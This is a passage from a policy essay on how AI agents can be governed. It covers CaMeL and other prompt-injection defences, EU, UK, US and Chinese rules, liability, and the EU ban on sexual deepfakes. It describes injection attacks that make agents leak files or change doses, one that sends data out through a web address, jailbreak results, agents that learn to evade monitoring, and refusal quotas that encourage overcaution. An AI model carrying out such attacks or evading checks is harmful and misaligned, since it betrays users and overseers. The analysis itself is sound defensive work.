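Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking systems. Its 629 security test cases place hostile instructions in the material that the agent reads. CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. Its designers, Debenedetti and colleagues, reported that it completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The protection therefore reduced the number of tasks completed by about a twelfth.

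Some losses are inherent in the design. If the employee says, "Do whatever the client asks in her email," the privileged model can't write a plan, because it never reads the email. Such requests are convenient, but they are also the ones that give a stranger control. Other losses come from weak planning and programming, and these should shrink. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) predicts that losses will fall as the best models get better at writing plans. It also reports that CaMeL is substantially more secure than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and tool filtering, which restricts the agent to a smaller set of tools.

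CaMeL's guarantee covers less than the benchmark result may suggest. It ensures that the interpreter enforces the policies, but people have to write them, and a policy that lets confidential files go to any address does not protect those files. The system also trusts the user's request and the output of some tools. An attacker can still change the quarantined model's output. If the employee asks only for a summary of the mail, a hostile message could make the summary false without triggering any tool.

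The strongest results of 2026 extend these guarantees and don't try to make the model immune. CaMeL checks its policies one action at a time, as the plan runs, so it may discover only at the last step that an approval is missing. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it starts. Their system turns the plan into a map of all the states it could pass through, and a program called a model checker searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. For the office assistant, the rule might be

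Always(sends a confidential file ⇒ a person has approved it)

If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. No tool has run yet, so there is nothing to undo. The method simplifies loops in a way that preserves possible violations but can add false ones, so it will reject some safe plans.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to systems of several agents. In its example, a database agent and a coordinating agent both receive the attacker's text through their tools, and CaMeL treats the text as untrusted in both. This matters because companies increasingly connect agents to one another, and a message from a colleague's agent can easily look more trustworthy than the email its content came from.

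Despite this work, prompt injection remains a serious problem in practice. The web-security group OWASP still ranked it first in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, with excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

### Limits a regulator could require today

A regulator can require limits in the software around a model, but it can't sensibly require a model that never confuses data with instructions, because every vendor would be in breach. David C, whose advice follows a European baseline standard for AI security, says developers should start by assuming that an attacker who controls the text an assistant reads also has direct access to its tools, and ask what the worst result would be. He favours safeguards that don't use a language model and so behave the same way every time.

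One such limit comes from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges would drop to that person's. While reading a stranger's email, the office assistant could do only what the stranger may do, so it couldn't open the merger file. The rule is simple but very strict. A stranger may not read the employee's inbox either, so the assistant couldn't compare the email with earlier messages from the same client.

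The "Agents Rule of Two", which Meta published in October 2025, is more flexible. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, through approval by a person or some other reliable check. Meta borrowed the name from a rule against combining untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privileges in the code behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison had already used the term "lethal trifecta" for a very similar combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

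The office assistant has all three properties, and its makers could comply in several ways:

| Change to the assistant | What the employee loses |
|---|---|
| It reads no text from outside the company | Summaries of clients' mail |
| It sees one outside email at a time, with no access to files or other mail | Answers that draw on earlier correspondence |
| It reads everything but can't send, change or delete anything | Automatic replies and filing |
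| It keeps all its abilities, but a person approves each outgoing message | Time, and some safety if people approve without looking |

The first change is harder than it looks because colleagues forward clients' emails and outsiders edit shared documents. Software would have to track where text came from, as CaMeL does, and not only who sent the latest message. The second change makes for a poor email assistant. An inbox contains both private messages and messages from strangers, so an assistant that reads all of it already has two of the three properties and has to give up the third or ask for approval.

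The third change barely interferes with summarising the morning's mail, since a summary only has to appear on the employee's screen. However, the makers would need to block every way for data to leave, including less obvious ones than a sending tool. For example, an answer can carry data out by making the employee's browser contact an outside server. The fourth change suits tasks that end in a message to a client. The approval screen should show the recipient and the attachment as the software recorded them, because a description written by the model could repeat whatever the stranger told it to write.

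A regulator could enforce these limits without a theory of how language models work. It would need a list of everything the assistant reads, the data it can access and the actions it can take, which a vendor can produce from the product's configuration. An inspector could then test the limit directly by giving the surrounding software the command that a tricked model would issue, such as sending the merger file outside, and checking whether the software refuses. The result doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing attacks, and it stays valid when the vendor replaces the model, as long as the surrounding software stays the same.

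The rule should specify what a system must do and leave the design open. A law that banned agents with all three properties would also ban CaMeL, which can have all three and still prevent untrusted text from choosing actions. A better rule would require that untrusted text can't cause a confidential file to leave the company unless a person approves or a fixed policy allows it. This answers part of Coglianese and Lazer's objection to mandated technology, although inspectors would have to judge unfamiliar designs and companies would have to decide which files are confidential.

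Vendors will object that such limits take away what customers are paying for. McCann describes Copilot's broad access across a company's systems as its core value, and an assistant is less useful if it asks for approval before every message. The objection is strongest for routine messages that contain nothing private, which a policy could let the assistant send without approval. It is much weaker for merger files, because few employees often send them to new addresses.

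Some harm would remain under any of these rules. A false summary could persuade an employee to pay a fraudulent invoice even if the assistant stayed within its limits. David C advises that systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. For the others, he recommends logging what the model reads and writes and which tools it tries to use. Attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right. If the software refuses an unexpected request to send a file just after the assistant has read a stranger's email, the company may therefore learn of the attack before anything leaks.

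## Rules and proposals that govern how AI agents are built

Governments have mostly written general rules on the security of AI systems, which set a goal or name an attack and leave standards bodies, procurement officials or developers to choose the design. These rules are less specific than a requirement that an email assistant refuse to send a merger file outside the company, which an inspector could test. Some lawyers and engineers want to go further and put technical limits on what an agent can do.

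| Text | What it names | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | A goal and several kinds of attack | Developers of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK code of practice and ETSI standard | Controls, as broad principles | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to them | Available since 2025 |
| US defence act, section 1512 | Attacks, including prompt injection | The Defense Department | Policy due in June 2026 |
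| US defence act, section 1513 | Risks, with controls to follow | Contractors, once procurement rules change | No deadline |

### The AI Act's goal

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The systems must also resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change the systems' use, output or performance. Article 15 lists attacks that developers must address "where appropriate", such as poisoned training data, attempts to extract confidential information and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't name prompt injection, but its description of outsiders altering a system's output would cover a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

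These are names of attacks, and a developer can respond to an attack with a filter, more training or a new structure. Article 15 comes closest to a structural rule where it deals with systems that keep learning after sale. The output of such a system can return as input, so a biased decision can make later ones more biased. The article requires developers to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. An engineer can check a design for this feedback path, much as one can check it for a missing trust boundary.

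Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but doesn't require them to state how well the system resists attack. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but that provision doesn't mention cybersecurity by name. Inspectors will therefore depend heavily on technical standards to decide what level of cybersecurity is appropriate. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they think scholars have neglected.

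Delays to those standards have already pushed back the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, says that late standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance made the burden heavier than expected. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The first group was originally due to comply in August 2026.

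The category matters as much as the date. A tool that screens CVs is high-risk because of what it is used for. The office assistant probably isn't high-risk, although it may see more confidential material and have more ways to send it out.

### From a British code to a European standard

Britain began with a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, which the government put out for consultation in 2024. ETSI, the standards body behind the password standard for connected products, published a related specification in 2025. It contained 13 core principles and 72 more detailed ones that a company can track, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. A full European standard, EN 304 223, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), followed in December. The digital-policy project CADE says its 13 principles cover five phases, from secure design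 to secure end of life.

In its announcement, ETSI (2026) listed prompt injection through outside material among the new risks from AI. The standard therefore addresses the office assistant's problem more directly than Article 15 does, but a company can ignore the standard without breaking the law. Wired-Gov reports that Britain will update its own code to match the standard.

Ministers could turn parts of the text into law, as they did with the code behind the password ban, but they would have to choose carefully. One of the AI principles, for example, is to enable human responsibility for a system. Officials can't check this with a quick test, as they can with the password ban, and a company could claim to comply by putting an employee's name on a form.

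### Defence contracts in the United States

Congress named prompt injection in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Defense Department 180 days to write a security policy for its AI systems that addresses "adversarial prompt injection", tampering, data leaks and several other threats. Congress did not specify how to prevent prompt injection, so the department could meet this requirement with either a filter or a strict limit on what agents can do. The department also had to review its own practices and report to Congress by 31 August 2026.

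*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the department to develop a framework of security standards and best practices, then change its procurement rules so that contractors have to follow them. The framework must cover disloyal insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft. The most capable systems are to get protection similar to that of national security systems.

Most of the list would protect an AI system from people by making it harder to steal a model or corrupt its training data, but little of it covers what an agent may do with access it legitimately has. A leak caused by a hidden instruction might count as "unintended exposure" of data, which the framework must also cover. The best practices that the department selects would determine whether a contractor then had to restrict the agent's tools.

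Congress also told the department to weigh the security gained against any slowing of AI development, and to tailor each requirement narrowly to the contractor's task. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Congress set a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a progress report but none for the framework itself. Where feasible, the framework must extend the department's existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive data.

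CMMC took from the fiscal 2020 defence act until late 2025 to finalise. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase on 13 July 2026 and began a review to reduce the burden of compliance. That phase had been due on 10 November. Contractors must still assess themselves under the first phase, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) describes short- and medium-term steps that the review's task force outlined in late October. The AI requirements therefore depend partly on a scheme whose future is uncertain, and it is unclear how much progress the department has made on them.

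### Why reviewing an agent's decisions may not be enough

European data protection law may already require more structure than any of these texts. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company must use technical means to restrict which data its agent can process and for what purpose, and that a policy for reviewing the agent's decisions is not enough to comply.

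Their argument starts from the duties of the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller is responsible for lawful processing and must be able to demonstrate it. If a company deploys an agent that can choose which data to use, the deployment is the company's own decision about the processing, so it can't blame the agent. The Dutch tax authority tried a similar defence after its scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The Dutch data protection authority rejected its argument that no human had decided to discriminate.

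Reed and colleagues doubt that correcting mistakes afterwards works well for agents, even when a responsible company does it, because the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. The agent's actions are hard to predict, and its explanation of them may be plausible but untrue. Reviewers may therefore learn that something went wrong without learning whether it will happen again.

The last step comes from the GDPR's requirement of data protection by design and by default. That requirement draws on work by Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, who held that engineers should build privacy into a system's architecture rather than add it later as a safeguard. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to draw up a holiday rota, and the assistant opens a folder of medical notes to find out who may be absent. A weekly review might reveal this, but only after the assistant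 had used the notes. If the assistant has no access to the folder, the breach can't happen, however it goes about the task.

This argument is strong for agents that handle sensitive personal data but weaker as a general rule, because the GDPR requires "appropriate" technical and organisational measures and lets controllers take cost and risk into account. A small firm could reasonably argue that a written policy is enough for an agent that only sorts public business addresses. The GDPR also covers only personal data, so the argument would not apply to a merger file that contains none.

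The duty is also difficult to meet in practice, because it falls mainly on the company that uses the agent, while the vendor decides which restrictions the product offers. If the product has no setting that blocks access to the medical folder, the company can only move the folder or stop using the agent. Reed and colleagues want regulation to reach suppliers as well, and cite British finance, where the regulator requires firms to secure certain promises from their outsourcing suppliers, including access for auditors. Suppliers have responded by offering special terms to financial customers. Similar requirements for agents could lead vendors to offer the permission settings that companies need.

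Their account also implies that technical limits have the advantage of not depending on monitoring, which a company worried about penalties has a reason to neglect. For example, blocking an agent's access to a folder protects the data in it even if nobody is monitoring the agent.

### What an agent can do and what its rules cover

In *The Two Boundaries*, Alan McCann (2026) makes the broader claim that trying to govern an agent's behaviour fails for structural reasons. He argues that every system that acts in the world has one boundary around everything it can do and another around everything its rules and checks cover. Different teams usually set these boundaries at different times, so the two seldom match.

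In McCann's example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks its outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent retrieves some sensitive data, writes it into a web address and passes the address to the browsing tool, which the filter doesn't check. When the browser requests the page, it sends the data out. The same filter searches email subject lines for credit card numbers, although the agent has no access to any. McCann calls this combination of a missing check and a useless one governance theatre.

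His criterion is that the two boundaries should be provably identical. He calls this coterminous governance, and it has two conditions:

- every action the system can take passes through a check;
- the system can still do the kind of work it was built for.

The second condition excludes the trivial solution of an agent that can't do anything. To meet both, developers separate computing from acting. The agent's code can run any calculation, but it can act only by producing a request, such as "open this web address". One controlled component checks whether the agent has permission for each request, then carries it out or refuses it. Operating systems treat ordinary programs in much the same way, and CaMeL's interpreter plays a similar role for language models.

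McCann bases the case against behavioural checks on a 1953 theorem by the mathematician Henry Rice. It implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour will comply with a given rule, unless all programs comply or none do. Suppose the rule forbids sending the merger file. For any program P that can't send files, a second program can be written that runs P and then sends the merger file. The second program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes. A checker that was always right about the second program could therefore tell whether any such P will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

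The mathematics is sound, but it proves less than the paper's subtitle, "Why Behavioral AI Governance Fails Structurally", suggests. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for all programs. It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe, as Claude's proofs for open-source libraries show, or to build a cautious checker that never approves a dangerous program but rejects some harmless ones. Rust's compiler works on this principle. The theorem explains why no filter can, in general, catch every danger without false alarms, but it doesn't determine how good a filter can be in practice. McCann accepts that several imperfect layers can be safe enough for many uses.

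McCann's own example also shows that a system can meet his criterion and still leak the file. If the company routes every browsing request through the controlled component, the component will check the request with the hidden data, but may well let it through because the agent has permission to browse. Stopping the leak takes a policy that blocks such requests, for example by allowing only approved websites or, as CaMeL does, by tracking where the data came from.

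McCann concedes that the structure enforces whatever policy it receives, even a bad one. If a company allows confidential files to go to anyone on its client list, and an attacker gets onto the list, the component will send the attacker the file and accurately record that it did. McCann's proofs of 454 theorems, which a proof checker has verified, establish that nothing bypasses the check, but they can't establish that the company has chosen the right rules.

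He also concedes that developers can't add this structure to an existing system as an extra layer. Most frameworks for building agents let the same code compute and act, so their makers would have to rebuild them. A law that demanded full compliance next year would put most agents on the market in violation, including ones that have never caused harm. Lawmakers could start with new products, as CISA and the FBI did with memory-safe languages.

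The concession may be slightly too pessimistic. A company can run an existing agent inside a container, a sealed software environment, with no network connection except through a gateway that checks each request. This would close the exit through the browser in McCann's example, though it wouldn't satisfy his demand for a proof. He lists containers among related methods that restrict systems structurally.

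Speed does not seem to be a serious obstacle. In McCann's measurements on one system, an action took a median of 0.23 milliseconds with the checks and 0.24 without them. The comparison used only 50 runs and did not measure the extra work for programmers, which he expects to slow early development. He works at Mashin, a company that probably has a commercial interest in the approach, though anyone can examine the proofs.

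The criterion is most useful to a regulator as a question to put to a vendor. The vendor would have to list every way its agent can act and show which check each action passes through. Even an official who doesn't understand Rice's theorem could notice, for example, that the list includes a browser but the checks cover only email. McCann doesn't claim that the approach governs what a model writes. It applies to actions, so a defamatory answer would pass through even a perfect boundary.

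### Product liability: harm first, then design

Even without these rules, courts can examine an agent's design once someone has suffered harm. Suppose a hospital's agent reads incoming messages and can change medication orders. A hidden instruction in one message makes it double a dose, and the patient has a seizure. The patient's claim begins with the injury, just as an output rule applies to a bad result, but proving a design defect requires evidence about the agent's structure.

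Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and whether not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The American Law Institute set out this test in its 1998 restatement of product liability law. In the hospital case, the patient's expert might propose the same agent with a requirement that a doctor approve any new dose. The manufacturer could reply that approval would delay urgent treatment, or that tired doctors would approve everything. Research on secure agents would help the court weigh these arguments, since benchmark results like CaMeL's give some idea of how much a safer structure reduces an agent's performance.

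The manufacturer might also argue that nobody could have foreseen what an autonomous agent would do. To deal with this defence, *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people who made and used it, since the system isn't a legal person and a court can't hold it responsible. The system's safety architecture would be a proxy for the standard of care. If the developer knew that the agent was unpredictable and still let it change doses unchecked, the unpredictability would count against the developer.

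Under this method, no official has to choose a design in advance. The method also adapts to new technology, because whether an alternative was feasible depends on what engineers could have built when the product went on sale. A claimant could use a voluntary text such as the ETSI standard to show what competent developers were expected to do.

Liability will miss many cases, though. The restatement's definition of a product mainly covers tangible goods, so the maker of a hosted assistant may argue that it sells a service. Product liability also mainly compensates for injury and damaged property, so a company that loses a merger would usually have to rely on its contract with the vendor. Even in the hospital case, the patient needs logs that connect the seizure to the message. The court then rules on one product, possibly years after other hospitals have bought it.

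### The case against design rules

Opponents of design rules can point out that engineers have only just begun to learn how to build secure agents. A law written before CaMeL appeared might have required every vendor to buy a better filter. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, a guide for organisations that adopt AI, warn that detailed practices become "a moving target" as the technology advances. Their earlier work distilled 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents into 258, so a lawmaker would have trouble finding one agreed method.

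They add that AI models are still software and that many established principles will still apply. One such principle is to give a program no more access than it needs, which is unlikely to go out of date when a new model appears. The objection therefore applies mainly to rules that prescribe a particular mechanism, and much less to rules that require only a function.

Detailed process rules carry a similar risk. Reed and colleagues criticise parts of the AI Act for encouraging companies to tick boxes. An official can easily verify that a developer ran a test or filed a document, but these steps improve safety only if lawmakers correctly predicted which processes would prevent harm. A process that suits credit scoring may be useless for moderating content. Vague goals avoid this mistake, but companies then have to wait for standards, as the delay to Article 15 shows.

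Cost is the next objection, and some evidence supports it. Difficulty meeting existing standards probably contributed to the Pentagon's suspension of CMMC, according to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*. European lawmakers cited the administrative burden on smaller companies when they amended the AI Act. A company with ten employees can't spread the cost of lawyers, assessors and a redesign over millions of customers, as a large vendor can.

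Not every design rule favours large firms. A new company can use a secure structure from the start, while an established vendor may have to rebuild a system that thousands of businesses rely on. The cost to small firms also depends heavily on how they must prove compliance. A rule that an official can check by sending a few test commands is far cheaper for them than one that requires a long technical file and an outside assessor.

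The hardest objection concerns faults that come from training. A hiring agent may have learned from past decisions to rank women lower. It passes every structural check because it reads only the CVs it should, follows no hidden instructions and sends its ranking only to the recruiter. The fault lies in the model's parameters, and its developer may be unable to say which ones cause it or which design choice would have prevented it. Reed and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an agent confuses correlation with causation or accepts risks that its user would not.

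Structural limits can reduce the damage from such faults. A company can require a recruiter to make the final decision, and can prevent a reckless purchasing agent from spending more than a set amount. The agent can still behave badly within those limits, and people may approve its suggestions without much thought. Reed and colleagues also warn that rewarding an agent for reaching its goal during training may lead it to look for ways around monitoring and guardrails. That is a reason to build the limits outside the model, but also to test what the whole system does, because nobody can write a rule against an unidentified structural cause. A rule against harmful behaviour, such as discriminatory rankings, applies even when the cause is unknown.

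## Lists of forbidden outputs: China's content standard and the EU ban on sexual deepfakes

China's output rules for AI are very detailed. Companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the Chinese public test them against a list of 31 risks, which range from incitement to overthrow the socialist system to the disclosure of trade secrets. The European Union's newest output rule, which has applied since 2 December 2026, is much narrower. It bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Both rules also affect how developers build and protect their systems, so neither is purely an output rule.

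### China's 31 risks

TC260, a Chinese committee on cybersecurity standards, set out the tests in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A company that files a generative AI service with the authorities submits an assessment based on this document. The national standard that followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The "GB/T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but it supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble with its filing. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have to pass the tests themselves, helped to draft the standard.

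Both documents sort the risks into the same five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of the state, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
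| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, unauthorised use of someone's likeness | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical or financial ones | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, useless answers | 20 |

Some of these risks are easier to recognise than others. A reviewer can usually tell whether an answer promotes terrorism, but "harming the national image" could describe almost any criticism of the government. Four of the five groups also end with a catch-all entry, such as other content that the law prohibits. A company therefore can't be sure that an answer complies, which gives it a reason to make its model refuse too much.

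### Passing the test

The standard deals with excessive refusal by testing for it. A company writes three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month:

- at least 2,000 questions that test the model's answers for all 31 risks;
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups;
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health.

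The company then draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the first bank and at least 300 from each of the others. At least 90% of the model's answers to the first sample must be free of every listed risk. The company has people check these answers and separately checks them with keywords or a classification model (software that sorts text into categories). The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

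Suppose, with invented results, that a company tests a new chatbot with the smallest permitted samples:

- 93 of 1,000 answers contain a listed risk, so the pass rate is 907 ÷ 1,000, or 90.7%.
- The chatbot refuses 287 of the 300 questions that it should refuse, or 95.7%.
- It also refuses 18 of the 300 questions that it should answer, or 6%.

The chatbot meets the first two thresholds but fails the third. To pass, it would have to answer at least three more of the harmless questions. The company could make it less cautious, but eight more risky answers in the first sample, or three fewer refusals in the second, would also make it fail.

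The thresholds apply to averages, so a model could pass despite failing every question on one subject. Suppose another model gives a harmful answer to every question about terrorism and makes no other mistakes. If the company has written only the minimum number of terrorism questions, they make up 50 of the 2,000 in the first bank, and the model's pass rate will be about 97.5%. It will probably pass the refusal test as well, because only 20 of those 500 questions, or 4%, have to concern terrorism and the model may get up to 5% wrong. Every risky answer also counts equally, whether it contains a mild stereotype or instructions for an attack.

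This method suits frequent, minor faults much better than rare, catastrophic ones. TC260's 2024 document tells companies to be careful with AI that may be able to deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for AI being used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But none of these dangers has its own entry among the 31 risks, and the main text of the 2025 standard omits the passage.

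An official who checks the results has to judge whether the questions were hard enough. Under the 2024 document, a company can assess itself if at least three people in positions of responsibility, including its legal representative, sign the report. The signatures give managers a personal reason to be careful, but the company can still choose easy questions.

### Rules on what the model learns from

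China's standard also regulates training data, which makes it partly a structural rule. Before a company collects data from a website or other source, it must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not collect from that source. The company must check each source again after collection and filter all the data before training. People then review a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and no more than 160 may fail. An automated check must also cover at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of the data checked must be clean.

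Other provisions resemble management rules. Companies must keep records of where data came from, get consent to use personal information and combine foreign data "reasonably" with Chinese data. They must train and examine the workers who label data, and someone else must approve every label used for safety training. An inspector can verify most of this from records without testing the model.

The rules on data and outputs support each other, since a model trained on little forbidden material is less likely to repeat it. But even a model trained only on permitted material can write a new insult from ordinary words, or combine harmless facts into a dangerous instruction. It is also unclear how strictly companies follow the harder rules. CSET, the American research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, doubts that the authorities can enforce them when Chinese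 companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### What changed in Chinese models

Comparisons between Chinese and foreign models show large differences, though they can't separate the effects of this standard from those of China's older censorship. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. Companies might have trained them to behave this way, but the models had also learned from a censored internet.

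The limit on excessive refusal doesn't prevent this, because the company decides which questions go in which bank. If it puts a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests among those the model should refuse, a refusal improves the score. The model also has to answer questions about China's political system while avoiding all 31 risks, which it can do by repeating the official view.

Tests of DeepSeek's models also suggest weak protection against risks that the Chinese authorities seem to care about less. The American standards agency NIST published the tests in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, wording that gets around a model's safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. NIST has an interest in making American products look good, but the gap is very large.

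The Chinese standard could easily miss such a weakness. It sets a minimum number of questions for each risk and requires the question banks to cover every language and medium that the service supports, but it sets no minimum for each method of attack. A model can therefore score well by refusing a direct request for malware, even if it answers the same request when it is made as part of a story. Companies must separately monitor user inputs for malicious attacks, which may protect a service in China but not someone who downloads the model and runs it elsewhere.

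### Grok and the European ban

In Europe, pressure for a new ban grew after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. From late December 2025, users of the social network X replied to photographs of women by telling Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, and later said it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothes. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

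Grok's users asked plainly for harmful pictures and got them, so a trust boundary between instructions and data would not have helped.

The European Parliament and Council added two prohibitions to the AI Act in July 2026. One covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law allows it for a legitimate purpose, such as a criminal investigation or a test of whether an AI system complies with the ban.

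The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirmed that both prohibitions have applied since 2 December. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Is a harmful picture enough?

A single illegal picture does not put the provider of an AI system in breach of the European ban. The provider breaks it only by offering a system that meets one of two conditions:

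- making such material is the system's intended purpose;
- the system's design or features make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

These conditions would probably apply as follows:

| Case | Has the provider broken the ban? |
|---|---|
| A website advertises that it undresses women and has no reliable way to check their consent | Yes, because of its purpose |
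| A general image generator undresses real people on request and has no safeguards | Yes, because the result is foreseeable and nothing prevents it |
| A generator has strong, up-to-date safeguards, but one user gets around them | Probably not, if the provider corrects the problem |
| Someone downloads a general model and retrains it on pornography | Probably not, because this takes significant modification |

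For general-purpose systems the rule is therefore a hybrid, because an official has to show both that the system can repeatedly produce the forbidden output and that its safeguards fall short. The European Parliament and Council give examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse, but don't require any particular one. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

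This gives developers the freedom that defenders of output rules want. It also has the same problem as "an appropriate level of cybersecurity", because an official has to decide how much reduction is enough. Competent experts could disagree about whether a generator that produces one forbidden picture in 10,000 attempts complies, though probably not about a website that advertises fake nude pictures of classmates on its home page.

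Companies that use AI systems face a simpler test. They break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so accidental results don't count. The AI Act does not cover people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so a teenager who uses it to make a fake nude image of a classmate may be committing a crime, but only under other laws.

### Whether officials can define and see the harm

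The EU ban covers a harm that lawmakers could define unusually well. The regulation lists the body parts that count as intimate and excludes cartoons, physically impossible bodies and unidentifiable people. It allows changing the background of an existing intimate picture but not exposing more of the body. Officials therefore face fewer hard decisions than they do under China's rule against "harming the national image".

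A precise definition can also leave out harmful content. The European ban does not cover realistic pictures of partly dressed people if they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis, so a provider could offer a tool that makes such pictures without breaking this ban. The victims might still have rights under other laws. A ban on "degrading" pictures would have covered more of the harm, but developers would have had to guess what it prohibited.

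A nude picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so the regulation expects providers of systems intended for intimate images to collect reliable proof of that person's consent. Even the part of the rule that rests on a system's purpose therefore also depends on how the provider has built the system.

Anyone with a browser can check whether an undressing website works. On the day the ban began, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that he and Benjamin Shultz had audited the biggest ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries. The two researchers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight sites removed some of her clothes and six undressed her completely without payment. The only safeguard was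 a box users ticked to confirm they had consent.

This test was cheap and informative. Because the woman did not exist, the researchers could check the sites without abusing anyone. They used the sites as any customer would, so there is little reason to think the sites behave differently with real photographs. Testing for child sexual abuse material is much harder because a successful test may itself produce illegal material. Outside researchers would need clear legal permission.

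Officials can't easily see pictures that people make in private. Someone who runs an open model on a home computer leaves no public trace until a picture spreads, and the person in it may never find out. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them.

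The broader number includes several kinds of exposure. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated pictures that were still online. The researchers also found pages that put the portraits or biographies of 22 members beside links to undressing tools. Other entries were old search results whose content might never have existed. Even so, the search covered only public pages about well-known people, and most victims are easier to overlook.

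Shultz and colleagues criticise the EU's earlier rules for applying after the harm is done, depending on victims to find and report the pictures, and putting the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small sites. A ban on the tools avoids the first two problems because an authority can act against a site before it knows of any victim.

### Volkswagen and the problem with tests

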